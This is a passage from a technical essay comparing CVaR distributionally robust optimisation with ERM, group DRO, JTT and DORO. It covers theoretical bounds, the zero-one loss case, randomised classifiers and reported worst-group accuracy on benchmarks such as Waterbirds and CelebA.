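In the last example, the average risks are 0.099 and 0.1, so ERM would make the same bad choice. The worst-case factor is not a reason to prefer CVaR DRO to ERM.

The reason to prefer it comes from the middle of the first chain. Subtracting $R_{\max}(\theta^*)$ gives

$$R_{\max}(\theta_C) - R_{\max}(\theta^*) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta^*) - R_{\max}(\theta^*).$$

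Minimising CVaR instead of worst-group risk raises worst-group risk by at most the gap between the two measures at the model with the lowest worst-group risk. This bound holds even when groups overlap or losses are negative, and it rises by only $\varepsilon$ if training stops with a CVaR that is $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. When losses are non-negative, the corresponding bound for ERM is never smaller, because CVaR is at most the average risk divided by $\alpha$. If Q is the model with the lowest worst-group risk, the worst-group risk is at most 1.5 for the CVaR minimiser and at most 2.8 for ERM.

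### When the two minimisers agree

Minimising CVaR therefore works well if the gap is small for the model with the lowest worst-group risk. We don't know in advance which model that is, so in practice we need a reason to expect a small gap for all the serious candidates. There are three such reasons.

The simplest case in which minimising CVaR also nearly minimises worst-group risk is when some model has a CVaR close to zero. With non-negative losses, if the lowest CVaR is 0.01, the minimiser's worst-group risk is at most 0.01, and so within 0.01 of the lowest possible. Such a model has to fit nearly every example, including the mislabelled ones. A large network can often do this on its training set, but the guarantee then covers only the training set. The choice of objective also matters less here, because an average risk of at most $0.01\alpha$ gives the same guarantee.

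Another condition is that losses are nearly constant within each group. If no example's loss exceeds its group's average by more than $\delta$, then no loss in the population exceeds $R_{\max} + \delta$. CVaR is an average of losses, so it can't exceed that value either, and the worst-group risk of the CVaR minimiser is within $\delta$ of the best achievable. When $\delta$ is zero, the objectives coincide. Model P meets the condition with $\delta = 0$, but under model Q some losses in group A are 1.24 above the group's average. Since Q has the lower worst-group risk, its failure to meet the condition is enough to cause minimising CVaR to select the wrong model.

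The third condition is that the tail set is the worst group for every candidate. CVaR and worst-group risk are then equal for each model, so they give the same ranking of models as well as the same minimiser. Liu and colleagues' results on CelebA provide a check of this condition. The tail fraction that worked best for them was 0.00852, which is the share of blond men in the training set, so the tail set was the same size as that group. But only 13% of the blond men were in the tail set, and people from other groups made up the other 87% of it.

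Ranking models by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by worst-group risk if the gap between the two is the same for every model, even if that gap is large. But mislabelled examples don't usually produce a constant gap. If they fill the tail set and have about the same loss under every model, CVaR stays nearly constant, so the gap changes whenever worst-group risk does.

### CVaR as a target in its own right

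The argument so far assumes that the goal is to minimise worst-group risk over named groups. The strongest defence of CVaR is that if any subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$ might matter, we should instead minimise the highest average loss among all such subpopulations. This quantity is CVaR itself, because the tail set is one of those subpopulations. Worst-group risk over the named groups is then a proxy for the target and only a lower bound on it.

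The numbers for P and Q fit this view equally well. Suppose the people with a loss of 1.5 under Q are correctly labelled speakers of an accent that nobody recorded. Their loss under Q is higher than anyone's loss under P. Adding them as a third group raises worst-group risk to 1.5 for Q and leaves it at 1.0 for P, so both measures now rank P first. The exchange argument also works in reverse, since two models can have the same average loss on every named group while one has a much higher CVaR.

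So does the guarantee. For a partition with shares of at least $\alpha$ and non-negative losses,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta^*) \le \frac{R_{\max}(\theta^*)}{\alpha} \le \frac{R_{\max}(\theta_C)}{\alpha} \le \frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta_C)}{\alpha}.$$

Minimising worst-group risk over a chosen list can thus leave CVaR as high as $1/\alpha$ times its lowest value. In the worst case, minimising either objective is an equally unreliable way to minimise the other.

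There is evidence that lists of groups miss some groups with high error. Li and colleagues found that errors in predicted warfarin doses varied much more between combinations of age and race than separate breakdowns by age and by race suggested. They also found that a model that classifies land use in satellite images performed similarly across regions and across years, but its performance differed substantially between combinations of region and year. Checking regions and years separately would have missed the worst cases. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) also points out that group-based training gives no guarantee for a group that wasn't on the list.

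Someone who accepts CVaR as the target may still want a second criterion. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024), which uses CVaR for unknown groups, notes that examples with losses below the threshold do not affect the objective. Under model P, the loss on group A could rise from 0.2 to 0.9 without changing CVaR or benefiting anyone. The paper describes the resulting solutions as weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model is strictly better for every group, although another might be better for some groups and no worse for the rest.

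This property also depends on what counts as a group. If every subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$ counts, the CVaR minimiser is weakly Pareto optimal. A model that was strictly better than the minimiser for all of them would also be better on that model's own tail set, so its CVaR would be below the minimum, which is impossible. If only groups A and B count, the property can fail, as with the modified Q, which was better than P for both groups but had the higher CVaR.

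### Which groups count

The disagreement is therefore about which sets of people or examples a model should serve well. In *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019) let a group be essentially any set of examples, chosen by features, labels or both, and measured how far any group's average loss is from the population's. They proved that no method can reliably estimate the largest such difference from finite data if all groups count equally, however small they are. Some rule about group size is therefore needed. CVaR uses a cutoff at $\alpha$, whereas Khani and colleagues gave smaller groups gradually less weight.

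They also thought that protecting all groups "could be too demanding", and offered a version limited to sensitive attributes such as race and gender. In their example, colour and height are sensitive attributes and wearing a hat is not. Half the people have a loss of 1 and the other half 0. Every group based on colour and height has an average loss of 0.5, but everyone with a hat has a loss of 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, CVaR is 1, while worst-group risk over colour and height is 0.5. Which number describes the model better depends on whether hat-wearers have a claim to protection, which can't be determined from the losses.

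The case for counting every set is weakest when membership depends on the label. Suppose an outcome occurs for 90% of people and no available feature helps to predict who the other 10% will be. A model that gives the outcome a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 on most people and 2.3 on the remaining tenth. Its average loss is 0.33, both overall and for any group based on the features, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 2.3. As with randomly flipped labels, the lowest possible CVaR is 0.69, which comes from predicting 50% for everyone. Minimising CVaR would therefore more than double the risk of every feature-based group. The people in the first model's tail set share only the less likely outcome, and a future population is very unlikely to consist entirely of such people.

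Mislabelled examples raise a similar objection. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* calls tail sets of such examples contrived because they match no meaningful real-world group. The loss on a mislabelled image may even be high because the model classified the image correctly. This is a good reason not to protect every set of examples, but it doesn't justify protecting only the groups that someone has already listed.

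Li and colleagues make the choice explicit. Their method averages losses over examples that share the same values of a chosen set of attributes, $Z$, and then computes CVaR from those averages. The most conservative choice is to include all the inputs and the label in $Z$, which gives ordinary CVaR if the examples are all distinct. If $Z$ contains only the group name, the average losses are 0.2 and 1.0 for P and 0.26 and 0.5 for Q. CVaR at 0.1 is then 1.0 for P and 0.5 for Q, which equals each model's worst-group risk. Either model can therefore have the lower CVaR, depending on $Z$. In the satellite experiment, adding the true label to $Z$ made the worst-case results much worse for all the models.

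How much the choice matters depends on the use. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality and admissions, because the minorities it protects may differ from the groups known to suffer from historical and social bias. They acknowledge that a criticism of Rawls also applies to their method, namely that the worst-off group is an abstraction, not an actual demographic group or individual. With CVaR, this group can also change from model to model, as it did between P and Q.

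## What changes when the loss is classification error

Models P and Q had the same average loss but different CVaRs. With zero-one loss this can't happen, because the CVaR of an ordinary classifier depends only on its error rate, and a lower error rate never gives a higher CVaR. Picking a classifier by the CVaR of its errors is therefore the same as picking it by average accuracy, apart from ties.

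### CVaR of zero-one loss

Let $e$ be the error rate of a deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same input. If $e$ is at least $\alpha$, there are enough errors to fill the tail set, and CVaR is 1. If $e$ is below $\alpha$, the tail set contains every error and is topped up with correct answers, so its average loss is $e/\alpha$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big).$$

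Minimising the error rate also minimises this CVaR. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024), Holland credits this result to *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), another paper by Zhai and colleagues.

In a two-class problem, an example's cross-entropy loss is above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ exactly when the model gives the correct class a probability below 50%. The model therefore misclassifies three of the ten images, those with losses 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. With zero-one loss, CVaR is 0.6 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 at $\alpha = 0.2$, regardless of which three images the model misclassifies.

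If at least one available classifier has an error rate below $\alpha$, the classifiers with the lowest CVaR are exactly those with the lowest error rate. Otherwise, every classifier has a CVaR of 1. The ordinary Waterbirds model has an error rate of 2.7%, so at $\alpha = 0.011$ its CVaR is 1, the same as for a model that gets every image wrong.

Something similar can happen with other losses. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the general form: if losses are non-negative and at least a share $1-\alpha$ of them are zero, CVaR is the average loss divided by $\alpha$. Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, but it comes close on examples that a network has fitted well. If $t$ is the threshold that cuts off the tail set, then

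$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le R \le \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,t.$$

When $t$ is much smaller than the average loss $R$, CVaR is almost $R/\alpha$, so comparing models by CVaR adds little to comparing them by average loss.

### An even model and an uneven one

Suppose two groups have shares of 90% and 10%, and $\alpha = 0.1$. One model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, and the other makes all its errors in the small group.

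| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the large group | 5% | 0% |
| Error rate in the small group | 5% | 49% |
| Average error rate | 5% | 4.9% |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 50% | 49% |
| Worst-group error rate | 5% | 49% |

The uneven model has the lower CVaR because it makes slightly fewer errors overall, so choosing by CVaR selects it even though it misclassifies almost half of the small group. CVaR is a valid upper bound on worst-group error for both models, but for the even model it is ten times the true value.

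No value of $\alpha$ gives the even model the lower CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.2$ its CVaR is 25% and the other model's is 24.5%. At $\alpha = 0.05$ they are 100% and 98%, and at 0.049 or below both are 100%.

### Other robust objectives

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for DRO with an f-divergence ball. This ball contains every reweighting with $\mathbb{E}[f(w)] \le \delta$, where $w$ is again the factor by which an example's weight changes and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The chi-square ball uses $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$.

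Write $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for the highest error rate under any permitted reweighting. Their first theorem has two parts:

- If $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)$ exactly when $R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2)$.
- If $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1) = 1$, every model with an average error rate at least as high as that of $\theta_1$ also has a robust risk of 1.

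With classification error as the loss, the adversary has only two kinds of example to reweight, right answers and wrong ones. Replacing the weight on each wrong answer with the average over all wrong answers leaves the risk unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, keeps the reweighting inside the ball. The same is true of the right answers. The robust risk therefore depends only on the error rate. It remains to show that the robust risk rises with the error rate until the risk reaches 1. After that, more errors make no difference because the adversary has already moved all the weight onto errors.

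For the chi-square ball, solving for the two weights gives an explicit formula:

$$R_{\chi^2,\rho} = \min\Big(1,\ e + \sqrt{2\rho\, e(1-e)}\Big).$$

This risk reaches 1 at $e = 1/(1+2\rho)$. With the smaller of the two radii discussed earlier, $\tfrac12(1/\alpha - 1)$, it reaches 1 at $e = \alpha$, as CVaR does. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the uneven model again has the lower risk, 69.7% compared with 70.4% for the even model. With the larger radius used by Zhai and colleagues, the risk reaches 1 at an error rate of only 1.2%, so both models have a risk of 1.

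Holland extended the result to quantiles of the loss, to tilted risk (which averages an exponential of the loss) and to a broad family of related criteria. The average of a zero-one loss determines its whole distribution, so any law-invariant measure is a function of the error rate. If that function never decreases, minimising the error rate also minimises the measure. If it decreases somewhere, minimising the measure can produce a worse classifier. The variance, for example, is $e(1-e)$, which is the same for error rates of 5% and 95%.

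### Training on a surrogate loss

For training on a surrogate such as cross-entropy, Hu and colleagues have two theorems, which need different assumptions.

Their second theorem assumes that the learner knows the data distribution exactly and can choose any measurable function, which in practice means any function. It also requires $f$ to be differentiable and the loss to belong to a class that includes the logistic, hinge and softmax cross-entropy losses. Under these conditions, the robust classifier predicts the most probable class for almost every input that the worst-case distribution gives weight to. At least one robust solution does so for almost every input in the training distribution, so it has the lowest possible error rate on that distribution.

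The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robust classifier predicts class A for some input although B is more probable. The adversary must have weighted A up relative to B, since otherwise predicting B would have given a lower loss. But the classifier's loss is higher when the true label is B, so the adversary could raise the total loss by moving a little weight back from A to B, which also makes the reweighting less extreme. The original weights therefore weren't the worst case.

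The theorem does not cover CVaR, because the $f$ corresponding to its weight cap is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond it, and so is not differentiable. Holland proved a similar theorem for binary classification and also had to exclude CVaR, because it ignores differences between losses below the threshold and so allows solutions that are optimal for CVaR but not for the error rate. In the earlier example of an unpredictable outcome that occurs for 90% of people, the CVaR minimiser predicts a probability of 50%, so the two classes tie. Breaking ties towards the rarer class would give an error rate of 90%.

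The third theorem of Hu and colleagues is closer to practice. It covers finite data and any model trained by gradients, including a neural network, as long as the output is a single number. Every stationary point of the DRO objective (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a *steeper* loss, one whose slope satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}.$$

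Here $\hat y$ is the model's output and $h(\ell)$ is the weight the adversary gives to an example with loss $\ell$. This weight never decreases as the loss increases. For CVaR, the minimisation formula gives the steeper loss as $(\ell - t)_+/\alpha$, with the threshold fixed at its final value $t$.

Hu and colleagues argue that DRO therefore also aims for the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution, while being more sensitive to outliers. This also requires the adversary to give positive weight to an example exactly on the decision boundary. The condition always holds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which $f(w) = w\log w$, because every example gets positive weight. With CVaR and a binary logistic loss, an example on the boundary has a loss of $\log 2$, so $t$ has to be below $\log 2$. This is true when the share of training examples that are misclassified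 or on the boundary is below $\alpha$. If the training error rate is above $\alpha$, the steeper loss is flat on both sides of the boundary, and an example can cross the boundary without affecting the objective.

### Why CVaR training can still differ from ERM

CVaR training with cross-entropy can still produce a different network from ERM, because a model of limited capacity can't get every example right and a steeper loss changes which ones it does. The two surrogate theorems also apply only to minimisers and stationary points, not to a network whose training stopped early.

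Holland gives a small example with just two linear classifiers to choose from. Suppose 90% of the data sits at two ordinary points and 10% at an outlying one. The first classifier is right on the ordinary points and wrong on the outlier, and the second is the reverse. With the outlier placed twice as far out as the ordinary points, the logistic losses are:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
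|---|---|---|
| Loss on the ordinary points (90%) | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Loss on the outlier (10%) | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Average logistic loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| CVaR of logistic loss at 0.15 | 2.72 | 2.13 |
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |
| CVaR of zero-one loss at 0.15 | 67% | 100% |

Holland uses the example for the maximum loss and tilted risk, but it also works for CVaR. Minimising CVaR of the logistic loss selects the classifier that is wrong on 90% of the data, while minimising CVaR of the zero-one loss selects the other. So the surrogate can change which classifier is selected, though here it changes the choice for the worse.

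In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 points with hinge loss and tested them on shifted versions of the data. The robust models had a higher average loss than ERM on the original distribution but a much lower one under the shifts. The most robust setting did best under large shifts. However, they compared the models by hinge loss, not error rate.

Hu and colleagues trained linear models with cross-entropy on eight datasets, using ordinary DRO with a Kullback–Leibler ball and a version whose adversary can reweight only whole groups, here the classes. They then measured the average error rate and the error rate under the worst permitted shift in class proportions. The table gives results for five of the datasets, in per cent, averaged over 50 random splits.

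| Dataset | Average error: ERM | Average error: DRO | Shifted error: ERM | Shifted error: DRO | Shifted error: class-level DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Ordinary DRO had a higher average error than ERM on all eight datasets. Under the shift, it did better than ERM on two, the same on one and worse on five. Each method did best on its own objective when measured by cross-entropy, so the optimisation had worked, but the gain in this surrogate loss did not carry over to classification error.

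With larger networks, these methods can differ very little in accuracy. Holland trained image classifiers on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tuned each method for validation accuracy. CVaR, chi-square DRO and tilted risk all reached about the same test accuracy. The tail fractions chosen for CVaR averaged between 0.54 and 0.86, so the tail usually included most of the data. This is roughly what one would expect from tuning for average accuracy. The results do not show how the errors were divided between groups.

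### Randomised classifiers

The identity $\min(1, e/\alpha)$ depends on every loss being 0 or 1. If the classifier draws one of several models at random for each prediction, its expected loss on an example is the probability of drawing a model that misclassifies it, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and no two are wrong on the same example. Then half the examples have one wrong model and half have none. A mixture that draws each model with probability 1/5 has an expected loss of 0.2 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its CVaR at 0.1 is 0.2. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1. A single model could be wrong on every member of a group containing 10% of the examples, but the mixture's expected error rate on any such group is at most 20%.

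The improvement comes entirely from averaging the loss over the draw of models before taking the tail. After the draw, about 10% of the predictions are wrong, so the worst tenth of the actual outcomes is again all errors. The lower figure still bounds group risk, because group membership doesn't depend on the draw.

Boosting is a way of finding models whose errors fall on different examples. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the zero-one loss of model $j$ on example $i$, and $\lambda_j$ the probability of drawing that model. By the minimax theorem,

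$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i,j} q_i \lambda_j \ell_{ij} \;=\; \max_{q}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i q_i \ell_{ij},$$

where $q$ ranges over the reweightings that CVaR allows. The left side is the lowest CVaR any mixture of the models can have. The right side is a search for example weights on which even the best model does badly. This suggests a procedure:

1. Train a first model in the usual way.
2. Find the permitted weights that make the lowest weighted error among the existing models as high as possible.
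3. Train a new model on the weighted data, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.
4. When further models stop helping, choose the probabilities $\lambda$ that minimise CVaR.

This is essentially LPBoost, a classical boosting algorithm based on linear programming. If, for every permitted reweighting, the learner can find a model with a weighted error of at most $g$, then some mixture of models has a CVaR of at most $g$. In the five-model example, CVaR falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as the models are added. Ten such models would lower it to 0.1, but no further, because CVaR can't be lower than the average error. Mixing doesn't help if all the models fail on the same examples, because the losses are then still 0 or 1.

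Zhai and colleagues based their Boosted CVaR Classification framework on this connection. Their algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, had better tail performance on four benchmark datasets than methods that train a deterministic model.

A majority vote is an alternative to a random draw. In the five-model example the vote is always right, so its CVaR is zero. In general, a vote weighted by $\lambda$ can be wrong only where the random draw has an expected loss of at least 0.5, so the vote's CVaR is at most twice that of the draw. But the vote is deterministic, so its CVaR again depends only on its error rate.

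### Lower CVaR without better group accuracy

Mixing models can lower CVaR without improving worst-group accuracy. A mixture's expected error on a group is the weighted average of its models' errors on that group. If the models all have the same group error rates, the mixture has those rates too, even when its CVaR is much lower.

The groups from the earlier example have shares of 90% and 10%. Each of five new models is wrong on a different fifth of the small group and a different 4% of the large group. Each has an average error rate of 5.6% and a CVaR at 0.1 of 56%. Choosing among them at random cuts CVaR to 20%, but the worst-group error rate stays at 20%. The even model has a higher CVaR than this random mixture, at 50%, but its worst-group error rate is only 5%.

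In a two-class problem, predicting by coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5 on every example, so its CVaR is 0.5 at every $\alpha$. That is lower than the CVaR of any deterministic classifier with an error rate above $\alpha/2$. At the Waterbirds value of $\alpha = 0.011$, a classifier would need to be more than about 99.4% accurate to have a lower CVaR than the coin toss. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* describes a related limit for its own objective. When the protected group size is small enough, the solution is a classifier that gives every class the same probability.

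There is also a limit on the accuracy that randomising can guarantee for arbitrary groups. *Fair for All* (2020) considers every group that some available model classifies perfectly. It proves that, for any dataset, there are collections of models for which no randomised classifier has an accuracy above the group's share of the data on every such group. For example, suppose there are ten groups of equal size and ten models, each right on a different group and wrong on the others. The probabilities of drawing the models sum to 1, so at least one group gets an accuracy of 10% or less.

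Mixing is more useful for worst-group error when the groups are known and the models fail on different ones. If one model has error rates of 0% and 20% on two groups and another has 20% and 0%, an even mixture has 10% on both. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) uses randomised models in this way to minimise the highest group error directly. Its guarantee for new data is weakest for the smallest group, because the possible gap between a group's training and test error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the group's number of training examples.

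## Training with CVaR: the procedure and its results

Training a network with CVaR takes only a few more lines of code than ordinary training. Both use small random batches and a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, but CVaR changes how much each example in a batch counts.

### The training loop

For a batch of $n$ examples, one step of CVaR DRO goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the batch and compute each example's loss.
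2. Sort the losses and find the threshold that cuts off the highest $\alpha n$ of them.
3. Average the losses above the threshold. If $\alpha n$ isn't a whole number, the example at the threshold counts for the remaining fraction.
4. Update the parameters with the gradient of this average, treating the weights as constants.

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used batches of 64 and settled on $\alpha = 0.2$, so $\alpha n$ is 12.8. The twelve images with the highest losses each get a weight of 1/12.8, the thirteenth gets 0.8 of that, and the other 51 get none.

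The weights can be treated as constants even though they depend on the parameters. They already maximize the weighted loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on the loss.

The minimisation formula leads to a different loop, which keeps a running estimate of the threshold $t$ and needs no sorting. Meng and Gower describe the simplest version, which uses one example at a time and a step size $\lambda$. If the loss is above $t$, the parameters take a gradient step of size $\lambda/\alpha$ and $t$ rises by $\lambda(1/\alpha - 1)$. Otherwise the parameters do not change and $t$ falls by $\lambda$. The rises and falls balance when a share $\alpha$ of the losses is above $t$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, however, one hard example raises the threshold 99 times as far as one easy example lowers it, and Meng and Gower warn that the method can diverge without careful tuning. Their version shortens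 any step that would carry the loss and the threshold past each other. It also gives $t$ its own step size because $t$, unlike the parameters, is in the same units as the loss.

### What small batches change

The batch loop does not quite minimise CVaR. Each batch sets its own threshold, which suits that batch at least as well as a threshold for the whole dataset would, so the CVaR computed on a batch is too low on average. For example, the ten losses from before have a CVaR of 2.0 at $\alpha = 0.2$. In random batches of five drawn from them with replacement, the tail is the single highest loss, which averages 1.60. With batches of one, the method is ERM.

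Small batches also change which examples the model learns from. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues used batches of 128 with $\alpha = 0.00852$, so the tail of a batch is barely more than one image. About a third of random batches contain no images from the true tail set, and in those batches the model trains on images outside it. In effect, the method includes examples with lower losses than its nominal $\alpha$ suggests.

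The gradients are noisy too, and Levy and colleagues bound the variance by a quantity proportional to $1/(\alpha n)$. They also built an estimator that removes nearly all of the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, but in practice its extra variance made it worse than plain batches with a well-tuned batch size and learning rate. On linear classifiers for digits and ImageNet photographs, their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the whole training set at every step.

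### When the network can fit everything

If a network fits every training example, its average loss, worst-group risk and CVaR at any $\alpha$ are all close to zero, so these objectives give no reason to prefer one such network to another.

With cross-entropy, once a two-class network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the loss on every example. If the output for the correct class is 5 higher than the other output, the loss is 0.0067, and doubling the outputs reduces it to 0.00005.

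The choice of objective therefore matters mainly when something stops the network from fitting every training example, such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters ($\ell_2$ regularisation). Liu and colleagues' best settings are consistent with this. On Waterbirds, the best penalty strength was 0.0001 for ERM, 0.1 for CVaR DRO and 1 for group DRO. On CelebA, it was 0.0001 for ERM and 0.1 for the other two. They cite earlier work, including that of Sagawa and colleagues, which found that reweighting methods need such limits on fitting.

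### Just Train Twice

In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared CVaR DRO with a simpler method of their own, Just Train Twice (JTT), which also needs no group labels on the training data:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collect the training examples that it misclassifies, which form the error set.
2. Train a second model with ERM on a dataset in which each member of the error set appears many times.

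On Waterbirds, the first stage lasted 60 epochs, and the second repeated each misclassified training example 100 times. On CelebA, the first stage lasted one epoch, and the second repeated each misclassified example 50 times. The first stage has to stop early because a model that has fitted all its training data misclassifies none of it, which leaves the second stage with no examples to repeat.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

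| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO (uses training group labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

CVaR DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 points on MultiNLI. Its gain over ERM averaged 5.9 points, compared with 16.2 for JTT. On average, JTT closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and CVaR DRO closed about a fifth. CVaR DRO gained most on CelebA, but average accuracy there fell from 95.6% with ERM to 82.5% with CVaR DRO. JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR DRO on CelebA, and its average accuracy was also higher, at 88.0%.

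Every method in the comparison used the same kind of network (a ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text) and oracle selection. Liu and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and added the smallest group's share only on CelebA, so the experiment does not show how CVaR DRO would have done on Waterbirds with the value of about 0.012 that the bound requires. They also note that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments-WILDS, so the gains on that dataset may have more to do with the rarity of toxic comments than with demographic identities.

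### Who was in the tail set

Liu and colleagues then used the training group labels to see which images CVaR DRO had concentrated on. They defined the worst group as the group where ERM had the lowest test accuracy.

On Waterbirds, the tail set at $\alpha = 0.2$ contains 959 images. During training, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of this set, and at some points only about 20% of the group was in it. The 10% figure must be approximate, since the group has only 56 images, which is less than 6% of 959. JTT's error set was 19% waterbirds on land and contained nearly 90% of the group.

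On CelebA, by contrast, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the tail set (13%) than of the error set (9%). But the error set was about ten times as large and included 95% of the blond men. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the tail set shrank steadily during training.

Even a perfect tail set would have had a limited effect on Waterbirds. Because weights were capped at 5, CVaR could raise the share of total weight on waterbirds on land from 1.2% to at most 6%. Group DRO has no such cap. The published error-set figures imply that JTT's 100 repeats raised the share to about 16%.

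Two further experiments on Waterbirds offer evidence about why JTT did better. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they instead removed all the waterbirds on water from the set, it fell to 80.7%. The mix of groups therefore mattered much more than the particular images, which counts against CVaR's approach of picking images by their individual losses.

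In the second experiment, they recomputed the error set during the final training run and retuned the other settings each time. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, 86.8% when they did so every 30, 72.1% every 20 and 77.1% every 10. CVaR DRO recomputes its tail at every step, so frequent updating seems to be part of its problem, although the evidence comes from one dataset and accuracy didn't fall steadily as updates became more frequent.

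### Outliers and label noise

Zhai and colleagues, also in 2021, attributed DRO's poor performance to outliers. In their first experiment, they trained a small two-layer network on COMPAS. CVaR DRO and chi-square DRO both did worse than ERM, and their test accuracies fluctuated from epoch to epoch. The DRO losses still fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimiser was working.

They next trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated the process from scratch on the rest. After five rounds they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels made the DRO methods unstable and inaccurate again, while ERM performed only slightly worse.

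The deletions are weaker evidence than the flips. ERM misclassifies about 31% of people in COMPAS, so many of the 1,000 deleted records may be correct and belong to people who did not do what their features predicted. We know that the flipped labels are wrong. We also know that with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, no model can have a CVaR below $\log 2$ at any $\alpha$ up to 0.4.

DORO adds one step to the training loop. After sorting the losses in each batch, it discards the highest fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. With the ten losses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this removes the image with loss 2.4, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ falls from 2.0 to 1.24. DORO cannot detect whether that image is mislabelled. If it is, removing it is an improvement, but if it is a correctly labelled member of the group with losses 2.4 and 0.4, DORO has discarded half the group.

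Batch size also matters, because the algorithm rounds down the number of examples it discards. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, it discards two images from a batch of 400 and none from a batch of 128.

DORO's bound on worst-group risk (Theorem 7 in the paper) has a floor that training can't lower. For CelebA, with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a smallest group that makes up 0.0085 of the data, the floor is about 25 times the root-mean-square loss. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the floor is more than 5, but an error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem can't explain the accuracies that DORO reached. By another theorem in the paper, if the loss has a bounded second moment, the clean CVaR of the model that minimises DORO's objective exceeds the lowest possible value by order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. No method that uses only the contaminated data can improve on that rate.

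The main experiments again used oracle selection. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs (five for CivilComments-WILDS).

| | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 72.2 ± 3.1 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |

Plain CVaR clearly beat ERM only on CelebA. Trimming helped on all three datasets, though the gain on COMPAS is tiny and the intervals for CVaR and CVaR-DORO overlap on CivilComments-WILDS. On CelebA, DORO also recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost, reaching 92.9%, compared with 82.8% for CVaR and 95.0% for ERM.

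The CelebA figures are for each method at its own best $\alpha$, which was 0.1 for CVaR and 0.2 for CVaR-DORO. At $\alpha = 0.2$, plain CVaR reached 49.9%, which is below ERM. Discarding half a per cent of each batch raised the result by 22 points at that setting.

Trimming made training more stable, but still less stable than ERM. With $\alpha = 0.1$ on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21 points for CVaR, 17 for CVaR-DORO and 9 for ERM. When accuracy varies this much, oracle selection can pick an unusually good epoch, so the results in the table overstate the accuracy to expect without group labels for validation.

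### Which tail fractions worked best

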